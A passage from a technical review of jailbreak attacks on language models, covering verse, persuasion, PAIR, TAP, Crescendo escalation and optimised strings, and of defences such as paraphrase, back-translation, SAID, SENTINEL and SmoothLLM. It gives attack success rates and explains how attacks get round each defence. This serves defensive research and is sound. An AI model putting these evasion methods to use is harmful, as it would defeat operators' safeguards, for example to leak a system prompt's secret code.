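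"Universal" in the title is too strong. Average success rates ranged from 72% for DeepSeek's models to 9% for OpenAI's and 5% for Anthropic's, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 verse did slightly worse than prose. The scoring was also fairly loose, because agreeing to engage with a harmful request could count as a success even without usable detail. The gap between prose and verse is still hard to dismiss, because both were scored the same way.

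Turning verse back into prose reverses the attackers' conversion, so a perfect rewriter should bring the average attack success rate down from 43% to about 8%. An allegory is harder to restate, but the likely mistakes are fairly safe. For example, if the rewriter takes a poem about an oven literally, the target model gets a question about baking. The operator should tell the rewriter not to preserve the user's style, because otherwise it might keep the verse.

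A transformation has much less to undo in persuasion and fiction attacks, because the attacker writes ordinary prose that gives a reason for the request, appeals to authority or sets the request in a story. Luo and Han made two attempts with each of 40 persuasion techniques and achieved 41% of goals on GPT-4o, compared with 11% for the plain request. On Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion achieved 3%, less than the plain request's 9%.

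A faithful paraphrase of a persuasive message is still persuasive. A rewriter could delete all justifications and stories, but that would change what people are asking for. A novelist's question about how a character might get away with a theft would reach the model as a question about getting away with theft. This is less of a problem for the shop than for a general assistant, because the shop doesn't need to help with fiction, but its refund decisions depend on the reasons customers give.

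The ordinary-looking questions from Addepalli and colleagues are even harder for a rewriter to handle because they have no pretext or unusual style to remove.

### Prompts that another model revises

Attackers can also have a language model write the prompt and revise it after each failure, as in PAIR. TAP works on several candidate prompts at once. It creates new versions of them, uses a second model to evaluate these, and discards the weak ones. GPTFuzzer mutates existing jailbreak templates.

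In Luo and Han's tests, TAP achieved 36% of goals on GPT-4o and 17% on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking model was Vicuna 13B, a weak model from 2023. The choice of attacking model can matter a great deal, so a low success rate may partly reflect a poor choice. In tests by Hong and colleagues, one attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 27% of the time when one model assisted the attacker and 61% when another did. The four assistant models succeeded on different requests, and an attacker who could use all of them would have reached 88%.

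Search can also find weaknesses that fixed disguises miss. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers only 4.7% of the time on average across 16 attacks, and most fixed disguises almost never worked. GPTFuzzer, a search-based attack, got harmful answers 41.8% of the time.

The prompts in this family are mostly fluent, so rewriting should leave their meaning largely intact. It might break a prompt that worked only because of its exact wording, but the attacking model can search for new prompts with the rewriter in place, so any protection measured on the old prompts will probably shrink.

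### Escalation over several turns

An attacker can start with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one over several messages. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model has already answered related questions and accepted some of the framing. Crescendo, the standard example, writes each message in response to the conversation so far and rewrites it if the model refuses.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five such attacks under equal conditions and found much less success than had been reported. One method's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three automated judges had to agree that the answer was harmful. Crescendo held up better, succeeding on 67.3% of requests on GPT-4o and 18.3% on GPT-5 under the same three-judge rule, with at most five turns and ten exchanges.

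Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's way of revising them and deciding when to retry. The resulting attack, CrescendoX, could use up to 20 exchanges. As scored by one judge, it succeeded on 38.7% of requests on GPT-5, 63.5% on Gemini 3 Pro and 86.2% on Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests in verse, but to 18.2% under CrescendoX and 21.4% under plain Crescendo. The verse and Crescendo tests used different requests, budgets and judges, but the results show that a model that resists odd wording can still be jailbroken over a long conversation.

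A rewriter that changes only the latest message should struggle when the harmful context is in the earlier conversation, because that context reaches the model unchanged. The latest message may only ask for more detail on the third point above, so nothing in it needs rewriting.

Zhang and colleagues tested CrescendoX against three defences. Back-translation infers a request from the model's draft answer and checks whether the model would refuse that request. It is the closest of the three to a prompt transformation, though it needs an answer first. Aligner corrects the answer, and NBF is a guard that follows the whole dialogue. These are the attack success rates, with the undefended figures from the main comparison:

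| Target model | No defence | Back-translation | Aligner | NBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

None of the defences came close to stopping the attack. Back-translation prevented roughly 15 of 159 successes on Llama. It prevented none on GPT-4o, where the small rise in successes is probably due to chance. Even the guard designed for dialogues made little difference, so escalation is a hard problem for defences generally.

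A better transformation would read the whole conversation and restate the user's current request so that it makes sense alone. It would also have to withhold the old conversation from the target model, or the earlier answers would keep influencing the next one. This could work well for the furniture shop, where "The second one, in oak" becomes a complete request to order a named table in oak. It would work badly for an assistant helping someone revise a long document. It also can't stop an attacker from asking for the pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards.

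### Predictions for each family

Attackers can combine families of jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues added many example exchanges to Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A rewriter that handles one technique may miss the other. The predictions below cover each family alone and assume a rewriter that restates the latest message in plain prose.

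| Family | Feature exploited | Predicted effect of the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised token strings | Exact tokens that make an agreeable opening likely | Destroys the string unless the rewriter copies it |
| Random variations (Best-of-N) | Varied responses to noisy text, over many attempts | Removes most of the advantage if the rewriter gives the same output each time |
| Fixed personas | A role that conflicts with refusing | Little to gain on newer models; paraphrasing may disguise a familiar attack |
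| Rules about the reply | A format that makes refusing harder | A summary may remove the rule; a paraphrase keeps it |
| Code, cipher or foreign language | A form that safety training covered poorly | Exposes the request if the rewriter can decode it |
| Request buried among other tasks | Attention to the larger task | Little effect unless the rewriter separates the tasks |
| Verse | Unusual style | Brings success down towards the rate for prose |
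| Persuasion or fiction | A reason or story that seems to justify the request | Little effect unless the rewriter deletes the reason or story |
| Prompts revised by another model (PAIR, TAP) | Whatever wording the search finds | May break old prompts; a new search can get round it |
| Escalation over several turns | Context built up in earlier messages | Little or no effect |

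## Rewriting the user's message before the model sees it

Defenders have four main ways to recover the plain request from a disguised message. They can reword the message, infer the request from the model's first answer, extract the user's goal, or train a rewriter. People often call all four "rewriting", but several leave the message unchanged and use the recovered request only to decide whether to refuse. This difference affects what happens when a method misreads an attack.

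One example can illustrate all four. The furniture shop's system prompt contains a staff discount code and tells the model to keep it secret. (A careful operator would keep the code out of the prompt.) A customer asks for a scene from a play in which a shop assistant reads the code aloud, and adds a string of odd tokens at the end. Suppose the target model refuses a plain request for the code but grants this one. The outcomes given for this example are hypothetical.

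### Paraphrase and retokenisation

In the paraphrase defence, a second language model rewords the user's message, and the target model sees only the new text. If a customer's message combines a request for a play with an odd string of characters, the reworded version might be "Write a scene in which a shop assistant reads out the staff discount code." The paraphrase removes the string but keeps the fictional scene, so it stops the attack only if the attack depended on the string.

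Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrase against strings computed with GCG, an early gradient-based search. GPT-3.5 did the rewording. These are the attack success rates, with the rate for the plain request in the last column:

| Target model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Plain request |
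|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought the attack success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco back almost exactly to that of the plain request, as expected from the consistency argument. Alpaca complies with nearly all plain requests, so paraphrasing gives it very little protection. Its rate fell slightly below 95% only because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful message and returned an apology, which Alpaca then received instead of the request.

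An attack may have to get past the rewriter's safety training as well as the target model's. But the rewriter can also mishandle harmless messages. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco.

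Two of GPT-3.5's settings would matter to a shop. The model chose its words partly at random, so resending the same message can help an attacker. It also stopped after 100 tokens, so a long complaint about a broken lamp might lose its ending. The rewriter varies a lot between studies, from GPT-4o to Mistral-7B, the small open model that Bayoumi and colleagues used.

Retokenisation keeps the words but changes how the software splits them into tokens. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging short fragments according to a fixed list of rules. The defence skips a random share of the merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". In the example, the model still receives the play and the odd string, but the string is no longer made up of the tokens the attacker computed. The operator must control the tokeniser, so the defence can't be used on models like GPT-4 that are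 available only through a provider's interface.

When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the tokeniser's merges, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also granted more plain harmful requests with retokenisation, 11% compared with 6% without it. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse requests in their normal tokenisation and refuse less reliably in an unusual one. If so, retokenisation moves every message into a form that safety training covered poorly.

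These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover only 7B models from 2023 and one kind of attack, the kind that rewriting should handle best.

### Back-translation

An attacker writes the message but doesn't directly write the model's answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, therefore start from the answer:

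1. The target model answers the original message. If it refuses, the user gets a fixed refusal.
2. If it doesn't refuse, a second model reads only the answer and guesses what request led to it. When several guesses fit, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the fixed refusal.
4. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

The guessed request is used only to test whether the model would have refused a plainer version of the user's message, and never replaces that message. In the example, the target model writes the scene with the code in it, and the second model guesses that someone asked for the staff discount code. The target model refuses that request, so the customer never sees the scene. This works only if step 3 includes the shop's system prompt, because nothing else marks the code as secret.

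A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless message. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues measure how well the guess S′ explains the first N tokens of the answer O:

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

If ℓ is below a threshold, the system skips the test and returns the original answer. This filter raised Vicuna-13B's average quality score on harmless tasks from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 without any defence. But it also lets an answer through unchecked if the second model can't work out what the answer is about. Wang and colleagues name ciphers as a likely weakness.

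Tests of back-translation used 50 harmful requests and three models that are now old. The defence cut the success rate of attack prompts prepared against undefended Vicuna-13B from 92% to 2% for GCG and from 92% to 6% for PAIR. But when PAIR ran against the defended system, it succeeded on 44% of requests. The scoring was lenient to the defences, since an attack counted as successful only if the judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm. Zhang and colleagues later found that back-translation did almost nothing against attacks that escalate over several turns.

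The method roughly doubled the time per harmless request, from 42 to 87 seconds on the test machine. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds. If the agent has tools, its first answer may be a tool call, such as issuing a refund, which the software would have to hold back until the test finished.

### Extracting the user's goal

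The next three methods try to isolate the goal of a message, and differ in what they do with it.

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens a message by extracting the user's core goal and checking whether the target model refuses it. It first tells the target model to ignore stories, examples and formatting tricks and state the goal in one sentence. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it into segments and extracts a goal from each. It then adds a short prefix such as "Can I" to each goal and sends it back to the target model. If any reply contains a typical refusal phrase, SAID rejects the original message. Otherwise, the target model answers the original message.

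In the example, the extracted goal would be to get the staff discount code. The model refuses that goal, so SAID blocks the message. Checking each goal separately should also catch a forbidden request buried among other tasks, if the extraction step finds it.

Chen and colleagues measured harm on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, averaged over six known attacks:

| Target model | No defence | Paraphrase | Retokenisation | SAID |
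|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 1.05 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 2.30 | 3.12 | 1.03 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.67 | 2.36 | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.03 |

SAID lowered the quality of harmless answers by 0.03 to 0.27 points on a five-point scale and increased generation time per token by 4% to 34%. These are good results, but all four models are from 2023, and a similar method, Intention Analysis, has looked much worse in a harder test. Intention Analysis asks the target model to state the user's intention before it answers. In the SAID tests, it scored between 1.00 and 1.06 on three of the four models, about as well as SAID.

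Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested Intention Analysis against PAIR on newer models. The attack still succeeded on 32% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 60% on GPT-4.1-mini and 89% on Qwen2.5-7B. Sometimes the model stated the intention without identifying it as harmful and then complied. SAID checks the goal in a separate call, away from the attacker's story, which should help, but it still relies on the target model to describe the attacker's text correctly.

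A developer can train a model to state the intention behind a request before answering it. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models to do this, using 100 disguised harmful requests and a larger set of harmless ones. PAIR's success rate fell to 19% on Llama, 40% on GPT-4.1-mini and 22% on Qwen. False refusals on XSTest also fell for Llama and GPT-4.1-mini.

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) adds the user's goal to the prompt as a note. A small classifier estimates the probability that each word in the message belongs to the user's real intention and keeps the words that score above 0.5. These words go into the system prompt after a phrase such as "The user wants you to", and the original message follows unchanged. In the example, the target model would receive the full play request and a note that the user wants it to read out the staff discount code.

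The classifier can only select words from the message, so an attacker can't make it answer or invent a request. For the same reason, it can't decode a cipher or restate an allegory. It also copies the attacker's words into the system prompt, which some developers train their models to prioritize over the user's messages. An attacker who learned which words the classifier keeps could try to place an instruction in the system prompt.

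On a standard set of attacks, SecurityLingua cut the average success rate from 35% to 1% across Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But in six of the twelve combinations of model and attack, the success rate was already 4% or less without the defense. The strongest attack, a random search combined with a written template, provides better evidence, because its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 78% to 3%. The defense added only 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per message. Li and colleagues report no false refusals on four sets of exam-style questions, but such questions look nothing like attacks, so this is weak evidence about how often the defense would wrongly refuse customers with unusual requests.

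A note helps only if the target model acts on it. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had fully succeeded and gave the original models the intentions written by the fine-tuned versions. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted almost all of the prompts and Llama resisted many, but Qwen, the weaker model, improved only a little even though the notes contained the right information.

SENTINEL, described in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checks the target model's answer as the model writes it. It relies on the observation that a harmful answer tends to resemble the part of the message that asks for it, however much other text surrounds that part. Every few tokens, SENTINEL uses the model's internal activations to compare short stretches of the message with short stretches of the answer. It keeps the stretches that match and measures how far their activations point in the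 model's "refusal direction", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. If the score is too high, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal.

SENTINEL is not strictly a prompt transformation, since it doesn't change the message or add anything to it. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a model through an interface can't use it. It may not protect the discount code either, because the refusal direction comes from generally harmful requests, and a line in which an assistant reads out a code may look harmless by comparison.

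Rewriting has shown strong results against attacks that seek generally harmful content. SENTINEL kept the success rate of seven attacks at or below 7.3% on four open models, including attacks that succeeded 90% of the time on undefended Mistral-7B. False refusals rose from under 1% to 1.6–3.1% on ordinary harmless queries, and from 2–16% to 21–34% on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Most rival defences in the same test refused more of these harmful-sounding questions, but SENTINEL's rate is still high.

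The SENTINEL team also attacked their own defence, with full access to Vicuna-7B's internals. When they optimised the attack to hide the goal, the answers often drifted off topic, and keeping the answers on topic made the goal visible again. The success rate stayed below 7%. This is encouraging, but outside attackers might find a way its designers missed.

### A rewriter that learns during the attack

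In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) train a small rewriter to learn which rewordings make the target model refuse, and its output replaces the user's message. Without such training, whoever writes the instruction for a paraphraser has to guess which rewordings will work.

Before deployment, the rewriter first learns to turn jailbreak prompts back into the original plain requests. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where the reward rises as the target model's reply gets closer to a refusal for harmful requests, or to a good reference answer for harmless ones. The reward therefore favors wording that gets the right response, whether or not it is faithful to the user's message.

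The third stage runs during use, to counter attacks such as PAIR that keep revising refused messages. Whenever the target model refuses, the software treats the message as harmful and uses it to update the rewriter, with this reward:

R = S(y, d) − α · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here y is the target model's reply, d is a standard refusal and S is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The second term penalises moving the rewriter's weights θ far from θ₀, their values before the updates, and α sets the size of the penalty. The software also keeps retraining the rewriter on old harmful and harmless examples so that it doesn't forget them.

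A long run of near-identical messages could still push the rewriter too far in one direction. The software therefore splits each update g into a part that repeats the direction of past updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥, and shrinks the first:

g′ = λ · g∥ + g⊥, with λ = 0.01

Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 was about 11 points higher.

In the example, the rewriter would ideally turn the play into a plain request for the discount code, which the target model refuses. If the customer then tried a song, the updated rewriter should be more likely to produce a wording the model refuses. But the published version was trained on general harmful requests, so the shop would probably have to supply examples of its own rules.

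Kaneko and colleagues ran five attacks against the defended systems. These are the success rates on Llama 3 70B, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard. SmoothLLM, which combines the answers to several randomly altered copies of a message, is there for comparison:

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | SmoothLLM | Learned rewriter, fixed | Learned rewriter, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (optimised strings) | 92% | 86% | 73% | 56% | 30% |
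| AutoDAN (evolved fluent prompts) | 91% | 85% | 72% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR | 98% | 90% | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP | 91% | 83% | 66% | 45% | 32% |
| LLMStinger (attacker trained on the target's replies) | 99% | 95% | 79% | 62% | 36% |

The results were similar on GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2. Across all fourteen combinations of attack and model, attacks succeeded 59% to 95% of the time with paraphrase, 50% to 79% with SmoothLLM and 23% to 38% with the updating rewriter. So training the rewriter helps, and letting it learn during the attack adds about the same improvement again. But roughly a third of the attacks still succeeded, which is too many for a shop to rely on this defence alone.

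The test may also overstate how well the updating version works. The rewriter kept learning across the whole stream of test messages, so by the time a new attack arrived, it had often seen many of the same kind. It would have far fewer attacks to learn from on an agent that gets one determined attacker a month.

Harmless answers did not get worse on Kaneko and colleagues' measure, perplexity, which is higher when the model's output matches a reference answer less closely. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o-mini, whereas SmoothLLM raised it to 9.2. But perplexity doesn't count false refusals, and the update rule could create some. If the target model wrongly refuses an honest customer, the software treats the message as an attack and trains the rewriter to make that refusal firmer. An attacker could also send borderline messages to make the agent less useful to everyone else. Retraining on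 harmless examples should limit this.

### What a misreading costs

All these methods will sometimes miss the forbidden goal. The consequences depend on which text the target model answers:

| Method | Role | Text the target model answers | If the method misses the forbidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Replaces the message | The paraphrase | The model may get a different, harmless request |
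| Back-translation | Decides whether to refuse | The original | The harmful answer goes out |
| SAID | Decides whether to refuse | The original | The attack reaches the model intact |
| SecurityLingua | Adds a note | The original and the note | The attack arrives with a harmless description of itself |
| SENTINEL | Decides whether to stop the answer | The original | The model finishes the harmful answer |
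| Learned rewriter | Replaces the message | The rewrite | The model may get a different, harmless request |

Replacing the user's message is safer when the rewriter overlooks something, because whatever it leaves out can't influence the target model. But when it leaves out part of an honest customer's message, the customer gets an answer to the wrong question. Methods that check the message and pass it on unchanged protect honest customers better, but an attacker only needs to get past the check.

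### Faithful rewrites of harmful requests

An accurate paraphrase can leave a jailbreak intact. Wang and colleagues show a PAIR prompt that casts the model as a criminal mastermind, asks for a plan to steal from a target, and tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence. The paraphrase kept the role, the theft and the instruction about the opening, in slightly grander words, and GPT-3.5 complied. Back-translation reduced the same exchange to one short request to steal, which GPT-3.5 refused.

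For this reason, paraphrase tends to do worse against fluent attacks than against odd strings:

| Attack | Target model | No defence | Paraphrase | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | Jain and colleagues |
| Evolved fluent prompts (AutoDAN) | Vicuna-13B | 96% | 70% | Wang and colleagues |
| Persuasive prose | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | Wang and colleagues |
| PAIR, run against the defence | Llama 3 70B | 98% | 90% | Kaneko and colleagues |

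The rows come from different tests, so only the broad pattern matters. The persuasion figure is better than expected for a faithful paraphrase, perhaps because rewording makes the message somewhat less persuasive. Other studies also find partial protection. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), paraphrasing by GPT-4o cut attack success from 71% to 49% on Claude 3.5 and from 73% to 44% on Llama 3.

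Personas can also keep most of their effect after rewording. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) describes personas that reduced GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to under 1%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the personas, refusals rose only to 27%, though a reply that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful.

The rewriter's instructions probably matter a lot. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a test suite for agents, includes one rewriter that must keep the original meaning and another that must change the input to prevent misuse and fit the intended task. The second is closer to what a shop needs. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) gives GPT-4 only the instruction that it is a rewriting tool and must output nothing but the rewritten text. An instruction like that may make the rewriter less likely to refuse, which would remove the extra protection that Jain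 and colleagues noticed.

### Rewrites that help the attacker

Rewriting can also remove the words that would have made the target model refuse, as when the summariser dropped a customer's admission about the lamp. Even light tidying could turn "I don't work for you, but give me the staff discount code anyway" into a polite request that might have come from an employee. Attackers soften wording on purpose. The method in *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) rewrites harmful requests into milder expressions with few signs of an attack.

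Polite phrasing alone may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues compared several prefixes for SAID on Guanaco. "Can I" worked well both for blocking harmful requests and for allowing harmless ones, but longer openings such as "Could you explain" made the model much less likely to refuse harmful goals. A rewriter that turns blunt commands into polite questions could have the same effect.

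In several tests, a rewriting defence did worse than no defence:

| Defence and target model | Attack | Measure | No defence | With defence | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenisation, Vicuna-7B | None (plain harmful requests) | Success rate | 6% | 11% | Jain and colleagues |
| Paraphrase, Llama 2 13B | PAIR, run against the defence | Success rate | 36% | 46% | Wang and colleagues |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3 70B | LLMStinger | Success rate, by fixed rules | 82% | 88% | Kaneko and colleagues |
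| Paraphrase, Vicuna-13B | DeepInception (nested stories) | Harm score, 1–5 | 3.14 | 3.46 | Chen and colleagues (SAID) |
| Retokenisation, Vicuna-13B | PAIR | Harm score, 1–5 | 3.20 | 3.82 | Chen and colleagues (SAID) |

Some of these increases may be due to chance or to the scoring. The rise on Llama 2 was five requests out of 50. On Llama 3, LLMStinger's rate rose when scored by the fixed rules but fell from 99% to 95% when scored by Llama Guard. Paraphrase lowered the Llama Guard rate in all fourteen of Kaneko and colleagues' combinations, so increases are the exception.

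The evidence against retokenisation is more consistent. On Vicuna-13B it raised the harm score for four of the six attacks, which fits the finding that unusual tokens weaken a model's refusals. Of the increases with paraphrase, the one for DeepInception is the most plausible, because the score also rose on Vicuna-7B, from 3.68 to 3.88. That attack hides a harmful goal inside nested stories, and a paraphraser that makes the stories read better may also make the attack more effective.

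## Answering several altered copies and taking a vote

A rewriter's randomness normally helps an attacker, who can resend a message until a rewrite lets it through. Smoothing defences try to make that randomness help the operator instead. They alter the message in several random ways, have the target model answer every copy, and go with the majority, so an attack has to work on most of the copies.

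### Random changes to the characters

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced the best-known defence of this kind. SmoothLLM handles each message as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the message.
2. In each copy, it changes a random share q of the characters. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, a "patch" replaces one continuous stretch, and an "insert" adds random characters at scattered points.
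3. The target model answers every copy.
4. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The rule in step 5 makes more sense with a crude judge than with an accurate one, because an operator with an accurate judge could withhold any answer it marks as a jailbreak. For optimised strings, Robey and colleagues used a judge that only searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It counts every real answer as a jailbreak, including a helpful reply about a broken lamp, so the vote in effect decides between answering and refusing.

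An honest customer therefore gets an answer to a damaged copy of their message. If q is 10%, an eight-digit order number stays intact in about 43% of copies, so the furniture shop's agent would often fail to find the order.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that answers the unaltered message, which restored instruction-following to its undefended level. As printed, the variant does this whenever at least one altered copy fails to produce a jailbreak. Under that rule, an attack string that stops working when slightly altered would still reach the model intact. The reported attack success rates are very low, however, so they probably ran a different rule.

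### When a majority helps

Suppose an attack succeeds on each altered copy independently with probability p. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the defence fails when more than half of the N copies succeed:

P(failure) = Σ C(N, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(N − t), summed over every t greater than N/2

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula gives these failure rates:

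| Success on one altered copy (p) | Vote over 2 copies | Vote over 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 70% | 49% | 85% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.8% |

With ten copies, voting helps only if p, the attack's chance of success against a single altered copy, is below about 58%. If the alteration brings p down to 30%, voting lowers the attacker's chance of success further, but if p is still 70%, voting raises it. The break-even point is slightly above one half because a tie counts as a refusal, and it moves towards one half as the number of copies grows. With two copies, voting always helps because the attack has to succeed against both.

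Voting is most useful against an attacker who keeps resending one message. If each rewording has a 10% chance of letting the attack through, a vote over ten rewordings cuts the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts from 65% to under 0.2%. Best-of-N relies on the same kind of luck, so voting should make it much less efficient too.

But p varies between attack prompts, and an average can hide this. If half of an attacker's prompts succeed on 10% of altered copies and the other half on 90%, the attacks succeed half the time on average, whether the defense uses one altered copy or a vote over ten. The vote only makes each prompt's result more predictable. This helps an attacker who has found one of the 90% prompts, because that prompt now works almost every time.

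The operator could use a stricter rule and answer only if the model answers all ten copies. With p at 70%, the attack would then succeed less than 3% of the time. But if the model wrongly refuses 5% of altered copies of a harmless message, the operator would refuse that message 40% of the time under the strict rule and almost never under a majority vote.

### SmoothLLM against strings and against prose

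SmoothLLM works very well against the attacks that inspired it. GCG strings succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna-13B and about half the time on Llama 2 7B. Robey and colleagues got both rates below 1% by swapping characters in more than six copies of each prompt.

Fluent prompts survive much better. With ten copies and a q of 5%, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR prompts from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The paper's headline chart instead shows the best result from many combinations of N and q, and the accompanying reduction for PAIR on GPT-3.5 is 29-fold, compared with about sixfold at the fixed setting. The fixed-setting figures are more useful because an operator has to choose N and q before seeing the attacks.

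The team also attacked their own defence. GCG needs gradients, and random changes to characters don't provide any, so they built a stand-in that adds noise to the model's tokens instead. They optimised strings against the stand-in and used them on the real system, where they worked no better than ordinary GCG strings.

This is weak evidence of robustness. The strings may have failed because the stand-in was a poor imitation, and the test covered only the type of attack that SmoothLLM handles best. Two later teams ran PAIR directly against SmoothLLM on Vicuna and found success rates of 49% and 60%. Kaneko and colleagues' attacks on newer models succeeded at least as often in the tests of their learned rewriter.

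### Rewriting the copies instead of scrambling them

SemanticSmooth (*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also takes a vote, but it rewrites each copy instead of changing random characters. The target model does the rewriting, using one of seven operations for each copy: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, or reformatting as a structured document.

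A small network, called the policy, reads the message and sets the probability of each operation. Training maximises this reward:

reward = E[refusal score on attack prompts] + E[correctness score on harmless prompts]

Each score is +1 or −1, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's random choices. The trained policy tends to select summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and these changes can remove a fictional setting. For harmless messages, it tends to select spelling and tense changes, which leave the request nearly intact.

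Ji and colleagues tested the defences on 150 harmful requests. The "fixed" columns show results for PAIR prompts written against the undefended model, and the "adaptive" columns show results for PAIR run against the defended system. Each voting defence uses ten copies.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B, fixed | Vicuna-13B, adaptive | GPT-3.5, fixed | GPT-3.5, adaptive | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
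| None | 94% | 75% | 76% | 57% | 64% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 42% | 65% | 43% | 45% | 53% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 44% | 67% | 39% | 41% | 50% |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 50% | 49% | 34% | 39% | 35% |
| Vote over summaries | 27% | 41% | 9% | 28% | 44% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 22% | 36% | 7% | 22% | 59% |

The learned policy gave the best protection in this table and least reduced the models' ability to follow ordinary instructions. SmoothLLM nearly halved that ability in GPT-3.5. But the adaptive attack overcame much of the protection. On GPT-3.5, SemanticSmooth blocked about nine in ten of the fixed prompts that had worked, but only about six in ten under the adaptive attack.

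The second and third rows come close to isolating the effect of voting. GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing in both GPT-3.5 rows, although the rewriting instructions differed. Ten paraphrases and a vote did only about four points better than one paraphrase, a difference of six or seven requests. On Vicuna they did slightly worse. We would expect this from the binomial argument if some prompts survive nearly every paraphrase and others survive almost none. Most of SemanticSmooth's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing a better operation. A single summary might capture a good part of that advantage, but Ji and colleagues did not test one.

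The policy trained on PAIR and GCG prompts, but it also did well against PromptRS, a random search that was not in the training data, which suggests that it learned more than how to recognise those two attacks. When PromptRS was run against the defended system, its success rate fell from 94% to 23% on Vicuna and from 85% to 11% on GPT-3.5. The 2024 preprint by Ji, Hou and colleagues, which has the same title, reports an adaptive test with AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts. SemanticSmooth roughly halved AutoDAN's success rate, from 90% to 42% on Vicuna and from 36% to 18% on Llama 2.

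Voting over translations, by contrast, left AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 at 40%, compared with 36% without a defense. The difference is only two requests out of 50, so it may well be due to chance.

### What the guarantees assume

Smoothing appeals to researchers partly because it can come with a certificate, a proof that the defence will work with at least a certain probability. Every such proof depends on an assumption about the attack.

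SmoothLLM's certificate covers a request followed by an attack string. It assumes that the string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack works when fewer than k of the string's characters have changed and fails when k or more have. The rest is counting. Let the whole message have m characters, of which m_S belong to the string, and let the defence replace M of them. The probability that a copy defeats the attack is:

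α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k up to the smaller of M and m_S

This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. Putting p = 1 − α into the voting formula gives the guarantee. Robey and colleagues print the formula with C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) should be, so its probabilities do not add up to one. When M is smaller than m_S, as in their examples, this error makes the guarantee look weaker than it is.

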